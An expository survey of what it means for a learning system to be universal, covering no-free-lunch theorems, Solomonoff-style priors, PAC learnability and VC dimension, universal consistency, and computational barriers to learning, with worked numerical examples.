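# Formal senses in which a learning system can be universal

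## What a claim of universality has to specify

Whether a single learner can succeed on every problem, or at least on every problem where success is possible, depends on how the question is made precise. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers of science have done this in different ways, mostly since the 1960s, and have reached different answers. Leading AI researchers also dispute the question in looser terms. Yann LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

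Specialists who agree on the mathematics can still seem to contradict each other about universality. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases…* (Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) refers to "the existence of universal learners". *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) argues that no universal learner exists, at least among learners whose only input is data. Both statements are correct, but explaining why requires some vocabulary, followed by a list of what the word "universal" leaves open.

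### Learners, losses and priors

A learner is a rule that takes data and returns a prediction, a classifier or an action. A learning situation is one way the data could arise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate both with someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 learning situations and 2⁷ = 128 learners, because a learner must specify a guess for each of the seven possible records of earlier mornings (one empty, two of one day, four of two days).

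Loss measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest kind, 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For probabilistic predictions, a common choice is logarithmic loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the learner gave to what actually happened. A fifty-fifty forecast has a loss of one bit, certainty in the right outcome has zero loss, and certainty in the wrong one has infinite loss. Risk is the expected loss on a fresh case. In the running example of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), a newcomer to an island tastes some papayas and forms a rule for predicting from colour and softness which ones are tasty. Under 0–1 loss, the risk of that rule is the probability that it is wrong about the next papaya.

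Regret is a learner's extra loss compared with another given prediction rule on the same data. On a million alternating bits (010101 and so on), a rule that always answers fifty-fifty loses a million bits and a rule with the alternating pattern built in loses nothing, so the first has a regret of a million bits relative to the second. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next 1 a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2), learns only the frequencies of 0s and 1s. On this sequence it loses about ten bits more than the fifty-fifty rule, which learns nothing.

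If the alternating bits are replaced with a million fair coin flips, the fifty-fifty rule again loses a million bits, but no rule has a lower expected loss. Its regret relative to a rival that uses the coin's true probabilities is zero. Because loss alone cannot distinguish a bad learner from a hard problem, Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, measures learners by regret when the data may be random.

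A prior is the set of weights a learner places on hypotheses before it sees data, and the posterior is the set of updated weights afterwards. The learner computes the posterior by multiplying each prior weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to the data, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a learner gives a prior weight of 1/1000 to "the bits alternate, starting with 0" and 999/1000 to "the bits are fair coin flips". After ten alternating bits the two hypotheses have about equal weight, and after twenty the alternating one has more than 99.9 per cent. A Bayesian mixture is a learner that predicts with the average of its hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by the posterior.

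Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. In the mixture just described, the prior supplies this bias. The mixture can never learn the pattern of a source that repeats 001 forever, because the prior gave that pattern no weight. Animals have inductive biases too. Rats that fall ill after eating a food learn to avoid it, but in experiments that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe, rats given repeated electric shocks after a meal did not avoid the food. B. F. Skinner's pigeons had a weaker bias. They were fed at regular intervals regardless of their behaviour, but they kept repeating whatever they happened to be doing when the food first arrived.

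### Programs and shortest descriptions

A function is computable if some program finishes on every input and gives the function's value. Addition, for example, is computable. Alan Turing made the idea exact in 1936 by modelling a clerk who follows a finite list of instructions using a pencil and an endless paper tape, a model now called a Turing machine. A universal Turing machine is a single machine that can simulate any other, given a description of that machine and its input. An ordinary computer is close to a universal Turing machine, except that its memory is finite.

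Some well-defined problems cannot be solved by any program. One is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever finish. A program that solved it would also settle Goldbach's conjecture, because a search through 4, 6, 8 and so on that stops at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes will finish exactly if the conjecture is false. But no program can solve the halting problem. If one could, we could use it to write a second program that reads the text of any program, tests whether that program would finish when given its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if it would finish and stopping if it would not. Given its own text, this second program would finish exactly if it did not, which is a contradiction.

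Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object on a fixed universal machine. A million alternating bits have very low complexity, since "print 01 half a million times" is a short program. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit sequences. Fewer than one in a thousand of these sequences has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the universal machine changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount that does not depend on the object.

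### Four things to fix

A claim that a learner is universal must specify the class of problems, the standard of success, the resources the learner may use and the rivals for comparison before it can be true or false. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a precise no-free-lunch result requires a stated learning problem and notion of success, and that weak enough choices make universal learning possible again. In the extreme case, the class contains a single learning situation, and a learner that always gives the right answer there is universal. Sterkenburg had earlier called success across a limited class "relative universality", while granting that the phrase stretches the meaning of "universality".

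In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that the Solomonoff prior, which weights data sequences by how likely random programs are to produce them, can handle arbitrary problems of inductive inference. They claim first that classification, regression and concept learning can all be turned into predicting the next item in a sequence, and second that computable data sources include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Computability limits what people and machines can calculate, but he sees little reason to think it also limits natural processes.

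The remaining three items vary just as freely. These results all use the word "universal", and they are all compatible.

| Result | Problems | Success | Resources | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No universal data-only learner exists (Sterkenburg and Grünwald) | Every way of labelling a finite set of cases | Expected error below 1/2 on unseen cases | Fewer examples than there are cases | Any learner, including one with the right labels built in |
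| A universal aggregating predictor exists (Sterkenburg) | Every binary sequence | Total logarithmic loss within a constant of each rival's | Unlimited data, and a predictor that no program can compute | Every computable predictor |

Goldblum and colleagues have in mind Solomonoff induction, whose guarantee favours data of low complexity. Sterkenburg and Grünwald rule out a different learner, one that would have to cope with every labelling, most of which are as patternless as coin flips.

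### The order of the quantifiers

The claim that for every problem some learner succeeds is trivially true. For any sequence of a million bits, a rule with that sequence built in predicts it without a mistake. The claim that a single learner succeeds on every problem is stronger, and it is false for bit prediction. For any prediction rule, we can construct a million-bit sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the rule gave a probability of at most 1/2. The rule then has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, and at least a million bits in total, on a sequence that some other rule predicts perfectly.

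A claim of failure must also specify whether each rule fails on its own sequence or all rules fail on the same one. The construction above yields a separate bad sequence for each rule. Sterkenburg shows that if the available rules can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one, there is also a single sequence that makes all of them fail infinitely often. The sequence defeats rule 1, then rules 1 and 2, then rules 1 to 3, and so on without end. A learner that includes this sequence among its hypotheses learns it easily, but that learner was not on the list, so "unlearnable" has a meaning only once the set of learners is specified.

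Deadlines raise the same issue. Write ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". Two common definitions then differ in the position of a single item:

- PAC learnable: ∃ learner, ∀ accuracy and confidence, **∃ sample size, ∀ learning situation**, the learner succeeds.
- Universally consistent: ∃ learner, ∀ accuracy and confidence, **∀ learning situation, ∃ sample size**, the learner succeeds.

The PAC ("probably approximately correct") definition fixes the number of examples before the problem is chosen, and the target is the best classifier in a class named in advance. Under universal consistency, the number of examples may depend on the problem, and the target is the best classifier of any kind. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses "universal" for this dependence on the problem, meaning that a property holds for every source of data but not uniformly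 over them. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) mentions an intermediate case, a 1988 model by Benedek and Itai in which the number of examples may depend on the rule to be learned but not on how the inputs are distributed.

Some learning tasks are impossible if one sample size must work for every source of data, but possible if the sample size may depend on the source. Bousquet, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially-Private Bayes Consistency*, study learners whose output must reveal almost nothing about any single example. Under PAC learning, which requires one sample size for all sources, no such learner can learn even a cut-off on a line, where everything above an unknown point gets the label 1. When the sample size may depend on the source, one private learner suffices for every labelling of points in a cube. It divides the cube into cells that shrink as data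 accumulate, and labels each cell by majority vote after adding random noise to the count.

The order can also change which learner is best. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies a learner that uses n examples to predict about as well as the best of M given functions. If the worst problem can be chosen anew at each sample size, any method that selects a single function from the list can have an excess error on the order of √(log M / n), whereas a method that blends functions can reduce this to the order of log M / n. For a thousand functions and ten thousand examples, these are roughly 0.026 and 0.0007, constants aside. If the problem stays fixed as the data grow, blending has no such advantage, because choosing the function that best fits the data already makes the excess error shrink exponentially. A blending method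 called Q-aggregation meets both standards when the list is finite. The paper also proves that no method can fully meet both for infinite lists.

### Storing a function and learning it

Expressive universality means being able to represent or compute every function in a wide class, whether or not data would lead the system to the right one. A lookup table is the simplest example. Twenty yes-or-no features can distinguish 2²⁰ objects, a little over a million, and a table with one entry for each can store any labelling of them. Filling in half the entries from data leaves the other half blank.

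A proof that a system *can* represent every function does not establish what it will do with a finite sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a predictor that returns the recorded label for any papaya in its training data and "not tasty" for all others. The papayas are spread evenly over a square of colours and softnesses, and the tasty ones occupy half its area. The predictor makes no errors on its training data, however large the sample, but its true error is 1/2. Similarly, a universal Turing machine can run any program, including the best possible predictor for a given source if that predictor is computable, but somebody or something still has to find the program.

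### Reliability, optimality and average performance

A learner is reliable for a class of learning situations if it eventually predicts correctly in every one of them. It is optimal relative to a class of rivals if it does about as well as any of them, whatever the data. A learner can be optimal without being reliable, as shown by the mixture with weight 1/1000 on the alternating hypothesis and 999/1000 on the coin hypothesis. The mixture gives every sequence at least 1/1000 of the probability that the alternating hypothesis gives it, so its total loss can exceed that hypothesis's by at most log₂ 1000, or about ten bits. Its total loss can exceed the coin hypothesis's by at most about 0.0014 bits. The mixture is therefore optimal relative to its two rivals without any assumption about the world. But on 001001001… it loses about one bit per symbol forever, because neither rival does better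 on that sequence.

Optimality is thus the more modest guarantee, which makes it attractive. Sterkenburg traces the idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who compared the forecaster to a blind man lost in the mountains, feeling for a path with a stick. The man cannot know that the path leads out, but if there is any way out, he will find it by feeling his way. A restriction to computable things is also easier to defend here, because it applies to the rival forecasting methods rather than to nature, and any method that people can write down as instructions is computable. Sterkenburg raises a borderline case. During the 2010 World Cup, an octopus named Paul picked winners by moving to one of two food containers, and it is not obvious whether Paul counts as a computable prediction method.

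A claim about average performance must also specify how much weight each learning situation gets. A learner can have an excellent average and still fail completely in situations with small weights. Reliability over the whole class would rule out such failures, and a regret bound would rule them out wherever at least one of the rivals does well. The ranking of learners also depends on the weights. If most of the weight is on alternating sequences, the rule with that pattern built in comes first. If the weight is spread evenly over all million-bit sequences, every rule that predicts a definite value for each bit averages half a million mistakes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask what could justify any particular choice of weights, and they find no good reason to give the even spread a special status.

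## The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, most of them from the 1990s, are about how well a learner can do when we assume nothing about the problem it faces. Some compare learners by their average performance over all learning situations, and these have led to the claim that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Others, which are less famous, concern a learner's worst case. They need fewer assumptions and are a better guide to whether a universal learner exists.

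### Three mornings of oatmeal

The oatmeal forecaster in Sterkenburg and Grünwald's example faces 8 possible three-day histories and can follow any of 128 rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. The table shows the number of mistakes for three of the rules, with T for a tasty day and N for a day that is not tasty. All three rules predict T on the first morning.

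| Rule | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tasty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Same as yesterday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Opposite of yesterday | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The row for "opposite of yesterday" contains the same eight numbers as the other two rows, in a different order. This is because, under any rule, each pattern of hits and misses comes from exactly one history. For the pattern hit, miss, hit, we know the rule's first guess, so we can work out the first day from the hit. The first day determines the second guess, so we can work out the second day from the miss, and the third day follows in the same way. Of the eight patterns, one has no misses, three have one, three have two and one has three.

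The same argument works for any number of days. If all histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error of 1/2, the same as a coin toss. Probabilistic forecasts do no better. If we measure a forecast's error by the probability it gave to the wrong outcome, a forecaster who always answers fifty-fifty has an error of 1/2 in every history. More confident forecasters do better in some histories and worse in others, but their average error is still 1/2.

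### The average-case theorem

Classification works in much the same way. Suppose three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell) distinguish eight kinds of oatmeal, and a learner has tasted six of them. There are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it makes no errors under one of these labellings, one error under two of them, and two errors under the last.

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, and Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved general no-free-lunch theorems. In the simplest version, each case in a finite set has one of two labels, and the training data leave out at least one case. If every labelling of the whole set has equal weight, every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the cases it has not seen.

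The proof is short. For any unseen case x, the labellings form pairs that agree everywhere except on x. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer for x under both, and that answer is right under only one of them. The learner is therefore wrong about x under exactly half of all labellings. This holds for every unseen case, so the learner's error rate on unseen cases, averaged over all labellings, is 1/2.

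With more than two labels, the learner again does no better than chance. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version in which ten possible labels give an expected error of 9/10. The result also extends to partly random labels, but it depends on 0–1 loss and can fail for other loss functions.

The restriction to unseen cases matters for the proof because a learner can get the seen cases right by memorising them. Learning theorists usually measure error over all cases, seen and unseen, but in large problems the two measures are often nearly the same. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of forty yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely. With fewer than a million training examples, the two expected errors differ by less than one in a million.

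In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready published a counterpart for optimisation, in which an algorithm searches for a low value of an unknown function by trying one point after another. All algorithms that never try the same point twice perform equally well when averaged over all functions on a finite set of points. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, on this average, an algorithm that always heads uphill is as good at finding low values as one that heads downhill.

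In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that this equality holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a function's values among its points always gives another function in the set. The set of smooth functions is not closed under permutation, because shuffling usually destroys smoothness. Igel and Toussaint think the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation either.

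### The worst-case theorem

If a learner's error averages 1/2 over all labellings, its error must be at least 1/2 on some labelling. This holds regardless of how likely that labelling is. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook contains a theorem of this kind with explicit numbers, and *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of it.

The theorem applies to any learner and any number of examples m that is less than half the number of possible cases. For each such learner and m, there is a source of data that some classifier labels without error, but from which the learner has a probability of at least 1/7 of producing a classifier whose true error is above 1/8.

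These fractions come from a short calculation over 2m equally likely cases. A sample of m examples covers at most half of them, and the learner's error on the rest averages 1/2 over all labellings. Its error over all 2m cases therefore averages at least 1/4, so some labelling must give it an expected error at least that large. If q is the probability that the error under this labelling exceeds 1/8, then the expected error is at most q + (1 − q)/8, since no error is larger than 1. This bound reaches 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7.

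The lower bound on error rises as the share of unseen cases grows. Twenty yes-or-no features can distinguish about a million objects, so ten thousand examples leave more than 99 per cent of them unseen. By the same reasoning, each learner then has some labelling on which its expected error is at least 0.495.

The proof averages over labellings with equal weights, but only to show that a bad labelling exists. The conclusion would hold even if that labelling were extremely improbable. Another learner that always outputs this labelling makes no errors on it.

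### Are all algorithms equivalent?

Wolpert used the average-case theorem to argue for the stronger conclusion that, for any two algorithms A and B, there are loosely speaking "as many" situations in which A beats B as in which B beats A. His best-known example is cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between several candidate learners. It holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation follows the same procedure but picks the candidate that makes the most errors. Under the uniform average, both methods have an expected error of 1/2 on unseen cases.

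Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept the theorem but reply that a uniform average is relevant only in a "uniformly random universe". On this view, the theorem shows only that all learners are equally good where there is nothing to learn. If all labellings are equally likely, then after 999 bad bowls of oatmeal a new kind of bowl still has an even chance of being tasty. Similarly, Lattimore and Hutter point out that if we give equal weight to every possible history of the sky's colour, a thousand years of blue skies are no reason to expect blue over green tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention that George Boole made the same observation in 1854: if every ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, the balls already drawn give no information about the next one.

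In his answer, Wolpert writes a learner's expected performance as the sum, over all possible labellings, of the labelling's probability multiplied by the learner's performance on it. The probabilities describe the world, so a learner does well only if it performs best on the labellings that have high probability. Uneven probabilities are therefore not enough to justify a particular algorithm, because they could just as easily favour its rival. Wolpert also shows that all algorithms again perform equally if we average over all possible ways of assigning probabilities to labellings (priors), because the high and low probabilities cancel out by symmetry. He concluded in 1996 that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the true probabilities favour it. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert 2021) repeats this averaging argument in a discussion of the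 philosopher Gerhard Schurz.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving equal weight to every assignment of probabilities needs a defence just as much as giving equal weight to every labelling. They also think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, since he claims that all algorithms are equivalent. In their view, critics who answered that our world has strong regularities conceded too much by accepting that somebody has to find the true probabilities of learning situations.

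It is not clear that such probabilities exist. If they are degrees of belief, we need an argument for choosing the uniform ones, and philosophers and statisticians have mostly given up looking for one. If they are physical chances, some random process must generate learning situations, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald find no adequate account of such a process in Wolpert's work.

The disagreement has narrowed since the 1990s. Wolpert now describes the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and says he does not advocate it. He is right that logic alone cannot rule out a world in which nothing can be learned, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree. But that is a much weaker claim than the claim that all learners are equivalent, which fails in some settings. For predictors of infinite sequences, Gordon Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) includes results in which, for every computable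 predictor, there is another that succeeds in all the same situations and in some where the first fails.

### Weighting simple problems more heavily

The uniform average also gives most of its weight to labellings without any pattern. There are so few short programs that, for the roughly one million objects above, fewer than one labelling in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ has a description even one per cent shorter than the full list of labels.

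The "conservation" in Schaffer's title therefore allows a learner to do much better on labellings with a pattern while doing negligibly worse on the rest. A learner that never made a mistake on any labelling with a description at least one per cent shorter than the list of labels would have to make extra errors elsewhere. But it could spread them over so many patternless labellings that its average error on those would exceed 1/2 by less than one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Lattimore and Hutter consider the patternless problems no more interesting than guessing coin flips.

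"No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning" replaces the uniform weights on labellings with a version of the Solomonoff prior, which favours simple labellings, and proves that some learner then has an expected error below 1/2. The proof keeps the number of unseen cases fixed while the total number of cases grows. If all the training labels are 1, the learner predicts 1 for the remaining cases. Otherwise it always predicts the same label, whichever of 0 and 1 has the lower expected error.

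The learner's advantage comes from the all-1s labelling. A very short program produces it, so its weight stays above some fixed positive number however many cases there are. The other labellings that fit the same training data have a 0 somewhere among the unseen cases, and their weights shrink towards zero as the number of cases grows. Predicting 1 is then likely to be correct. In all other situations the learner does no worse than chance, so its overall average is slightly better than chance.

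Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. They give a more useful guarantee for a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its training data, provided the training cases are chosen at random. Its error is then at most roughly 2K/(θn), where K is the complexity of the true labelling in bits, n is the number of cases and θ is the fraction of them used for training. With a million cases, 10 per cent of them used for training, and a true labelling of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 2 per cent, ignoring some constants. No program can compute this learner exactly, although ordinary compression software can approximate the measure of complexity it uses.

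Random selection of the training cases is essential here. Suppose the cases are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the correct label is the first bit. A learner trained only on the eight strings that start with 0 will probably label every string 0, which is wrong for the other eight. If the training strings are chosen by coin toss instead, the learner will probably find the right rule.

Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter have assumed a particular prior, which is consistent with his theorems. He is correct, and they acknowledge that their weighting is a bias, though they call it a universal one because it does not favour one style of structured problem over another. Uneven weights alone are not enough, since some uneven but symmetrical weightings still make all learners equal. Lattimore and Hutter's result does undermine a common inference from the average-case theorem, that no general-purpose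 algorithm can beat chance on average. The mathematics does not settle whether the world favours simple labellings.

### Learners that need more than data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main proposal is to distinguish two kinds of learner. Data-only learners, such as the oatmeal rules, are functions of the data alone. Model-dependent learners also need a model, their term for an input that expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. Bayesian updating, for example, has no defined output without a prior. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data, needs a set of classifiers to pick from, and cross-validation needs a list of candidate learners.

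Cross-validation makes better use of whatever model it gets than its opposite does. A simple form of cross-validation trains m candidate classifiers on the first half of n examples and chooses the one that makes the fewest errors on the second half. The expected error of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(log m / n), where log is the natural logarithm. This holds for every source of data, as long as the examples are independent draws from it.

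Suppose the candidates are the k-nearest-neighbour methods for k from 1 to 100, each of which gives a new case the majority label among the k most similar training cases. With ten thousand examples, the bound is about 2.1 percentage points. If the best candidate has an expected error of 5 per cent and the worst has 40 per cent, cross-validation will have an expected error of at most about 7 per cent. The same reasoning applied to the worst candidate shows that anti-cross-validation will have an expected error of at least about 38 per cent.

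This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, by which the two methods do equally well on average. Anti-cross-validation can win only if the best and worst candidates are within about 0.043 of each other, and never by more than that, whereas cross-validation can win by a wide margin. The averages are equal because, under nearly all labellings, every candidate does about as well as a coin toss, so the choice between them makes little difference. Wolpert has speculated that this kind of asymmetry, where one method sometimes wins by an amount the other never does, might eventually justify cross-validation.

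He also objects that guarantees like this one fix the true source and average over the data sets it might produce, whereas a scientist has one data set and does not know the source. Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians have long disagreed about this, and a Bayesian may still want a prior before choosing a method. But because the bound holds for every source, it also holds on average under any prior over sources, including the uniform one.

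Justifying the model itself is harder. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that it is circular to justify reasoning from past to future by its past success. In Wolpert's version, two universes could match on every experiment so far and differ on the next, so we could not use existing data to determine which one we live in. Hume thought all such reasoning depended on a single principle, that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober found a mistake in the order of the quantifiers here. Every inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one.

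Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that machine learning fits Sober's picture, with a different local assumption for each application. They admit that this does not defeat Hume, since each assumption needs its own justification, and so on without end. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) accepts that absolute justification is impossible and asks instead how to proceed rationally from the assumptions we already have. The distinction between method and model is less clear for deep neural networks. They can represent so many functions that we can infer little from that set about which one training will find.

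### No universal data-only learner

In place of equivalence, Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that every data-only learner does badly in some learning situation where another data-only learner does well. The worst-case theorem is one instance of this claim, and it requires no probabilities over learning situations.

The result also applies to model-dependent learners, because choosing a model turns them into data-only learners. Cross-validation over the hundred nearest-neighbour candidates is a fixed function of the data, so it fails on some labellings. The same procedure would succeed on some of these with a better list of candidates. The advantage of a model-dependent learner is that the user can change the list when there is reason to. The theorem covers that decision only if the user makes it by a fixed rule.

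In the worst-case theorem, the bad labelling can also depend on the number of examples, so a learner could fail on some labelling at every sample size and still succeed on each of those labellings given enough data.

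## Learning from a bounded sample and learning eventually

A learner that fails on a different labelling at each sample size cannot meet the PAC standard, but it can still be universally consistent.

### Accuracy, confidence and sample size

Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning in 1984. The user picks an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ, both between 0 and 1. A class H of classifiers is PAC learnable if some learner, given at least m(ε, δ) independent examples from a data source, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a classifier whose true error is within ε of the lowest in H. The same learner and the same function m must work for every ε, every δ and every data source.

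Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the definition needs both parameters. A sample may miss rare cases, so no learner can count on being exactly right. It may also be unrepresentative through bad luck, so no learner can be certain of coming close. The definition also requires future cases to come from the same source as the training examples. In Servedio's example, an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah may get no benefit from that knowledge in a rain forest.

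### Finite lists and short descriptions

Suppose H is a list of N classifiers, one of which makes no errors. Learning theorists call this the realizable case. In the agnostic case, every classifier in H may make errors.

A classifier with a true error above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets n independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that any such classifier on the list fits the whole sample is therefore at most N·e^(−εn). This equals δ when

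n = (ln N + ln 1/δ) / ε.

With that many examples, the learner can return any classifier that fits the sample.

Suppose H contains every rule, such as "warm and not sour", that requires, forbids or ignores each of twenty yes-or-no features. There are 3²⁰ such rules, or about 3.5 billion, and 532 examples are enough for an error of at most 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. If H instead contains every labelling of the million or so objects that twenty features distinguish, the formula gives 14.5 million examples, more than the number of objects.

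In the agnostic case we need to know how far a classifier's error on the sample can stray from its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that n examples understate the error of one given classifier by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The probability that this happens to any of N classifiers is at most N·e^(−2nt²), which equals δ when

t = √((ln N + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

Goldblum and colleagues imagine a practitioner who chooses among 100 million models by their error on 20,000 validation examples. Here ln N is about 18.4 and, with δ = 0.01, ln 1/δ is about 4.6, so t = √(23.0/40,000), or about 0.024. With 99 per cent confidence, no model's true error exceeds its validation error by more than 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues print "less than 3.4%", which is also true, but the formula gives 3.4 if the 2 in the denominator is left out. Choosing among a trillion models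 would raise the margin only to 2.8 points. The calculation holds only if nobody used the validation examples to build the models, and it doesn't show that any of the models is good.

The bound need not treat all classifiers alike. Give each classifier h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that sum to at most 1, and allow it a share δ·P(h) of the total risk of failure. The same steps then give each h its own margin of √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n), even on an infinite list. One way to choose the weights is to describe each classifier by a string of L(h) bits, with no string forming the start of another, and set P(h) = 2^(−L(h)). The margin becomes

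√((L(h)·ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

With 20,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the bound on the gap between training error and true error is about 4 percentage points for a classifier with a 100-bit description and 13 percentage points for one with a 1,000-bit description.

Goldblum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice of a model's design. A near state-of-the-art vision model fits into 280 characters of code, and they conclude that tens of thousands of data points are enough to select among all designs that short. This is optimistic, because 280 characters at eight bits each is 2,240 bits, which gives a margin of about 20 percentage points with 20,000 examples and 9 with 100,000.

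The derivation holds even if the classifiers with short descriptions are not simple in any ordinary sense. Sterkenburg quotes Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that an arbitrary collection of the same size would give identical results. A user could assign the shortest strings to the most convoluted classifiers and get an equally valid guarantee, though it would be of little use unless one of those classifiers happened to fit the data.

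### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Cut-offs on a line are easy to learn, even though an unweighted count of classifiers fails for them because there are infinitely many. Suppose the learner places its cut-off at the lowest example with the label 1. It then makes errors only in the gap between the true cut-off and that example. The error exceeds 5 per cent only if no example falls in the strip just above the true cut-off that holds 5 per cent of the probability. With 90 examples, the probability of this is 0.95⁹⁰, which is below 1 per cent.

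Whether a bounded sample is enough depends on how many ways the class can label a given set of points. A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Cut-offs shatter any single point but no pair, since no cut-off gives the lower point a 1 and the higher point a 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because they cannot label three points 1, 0, 1. The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to the VC dimension. For example, the sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

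A class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite, in which case empirical risk minimisation learns it. In Sterkenburg's version, the number of examples needed is, up to constant factors, (d + ln 1/δ)/ε². The proof that finite dimension is sufficient refines the argument for finite lists. A class of dimension d produces at most on the order of nᵈ labellings of n points. For example, cut-offs can label a thousand points in only 1,001 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable ways. The proof that finite dimension is necessary applies the worst-case theorem to a shattered set twice as large as the sample.

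The class of all functions on an infinite domain shatters every finite set, so it is not PAC learnable, and no universal learner exists in the PAC sense.

Some kinds of learning have no such simple criterion. *Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David et al., 2019) studies learners that must pick a set with nearly the highest probability in a given family. For one such family, the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute that it is learnable.

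### Running time

A sample can determine the answer even when there is no practical way to find it. A parity rule picks some of the input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Inputs of 1,000 bits have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parity rules. Without noise, each example is a linear equation, and a computer can quickly find the right rule by solving these equations. Now suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly at random and each label has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. The right rule has an error of 10 per cent and every other rule has an error of 50 per cent, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 9,000 examples almost certainly single out the right one. But Servedio reports that the fastest known algorithm for n bits takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), and that the problem is commonly believed to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

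Proofs of such barriers generally need an assumption, because if P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. Checking whether a proposed classifier fits a sample is quick, so finding one would be too. Results about learners with no restriction on their output usually rest on stronger assumptions from cryptography. The output of a secure cipher looks random to anyone without the key, so a learner that could predict it from examples would break the cipher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives some lower bounds on running time from the weaker assumption that NP-hard problems are hard, by also counting how many examples the learner uses.

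Many of the cryptographic results concern halfspaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient learner can learn intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions, for any fixed ε > 0. This result covers some small two-layer networks, but only for learners that must work for every distribution of inputs. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) shows that learning a single halfspace with noisy labels and bell-curve inputs is hard if Learning With Errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors, is hard.

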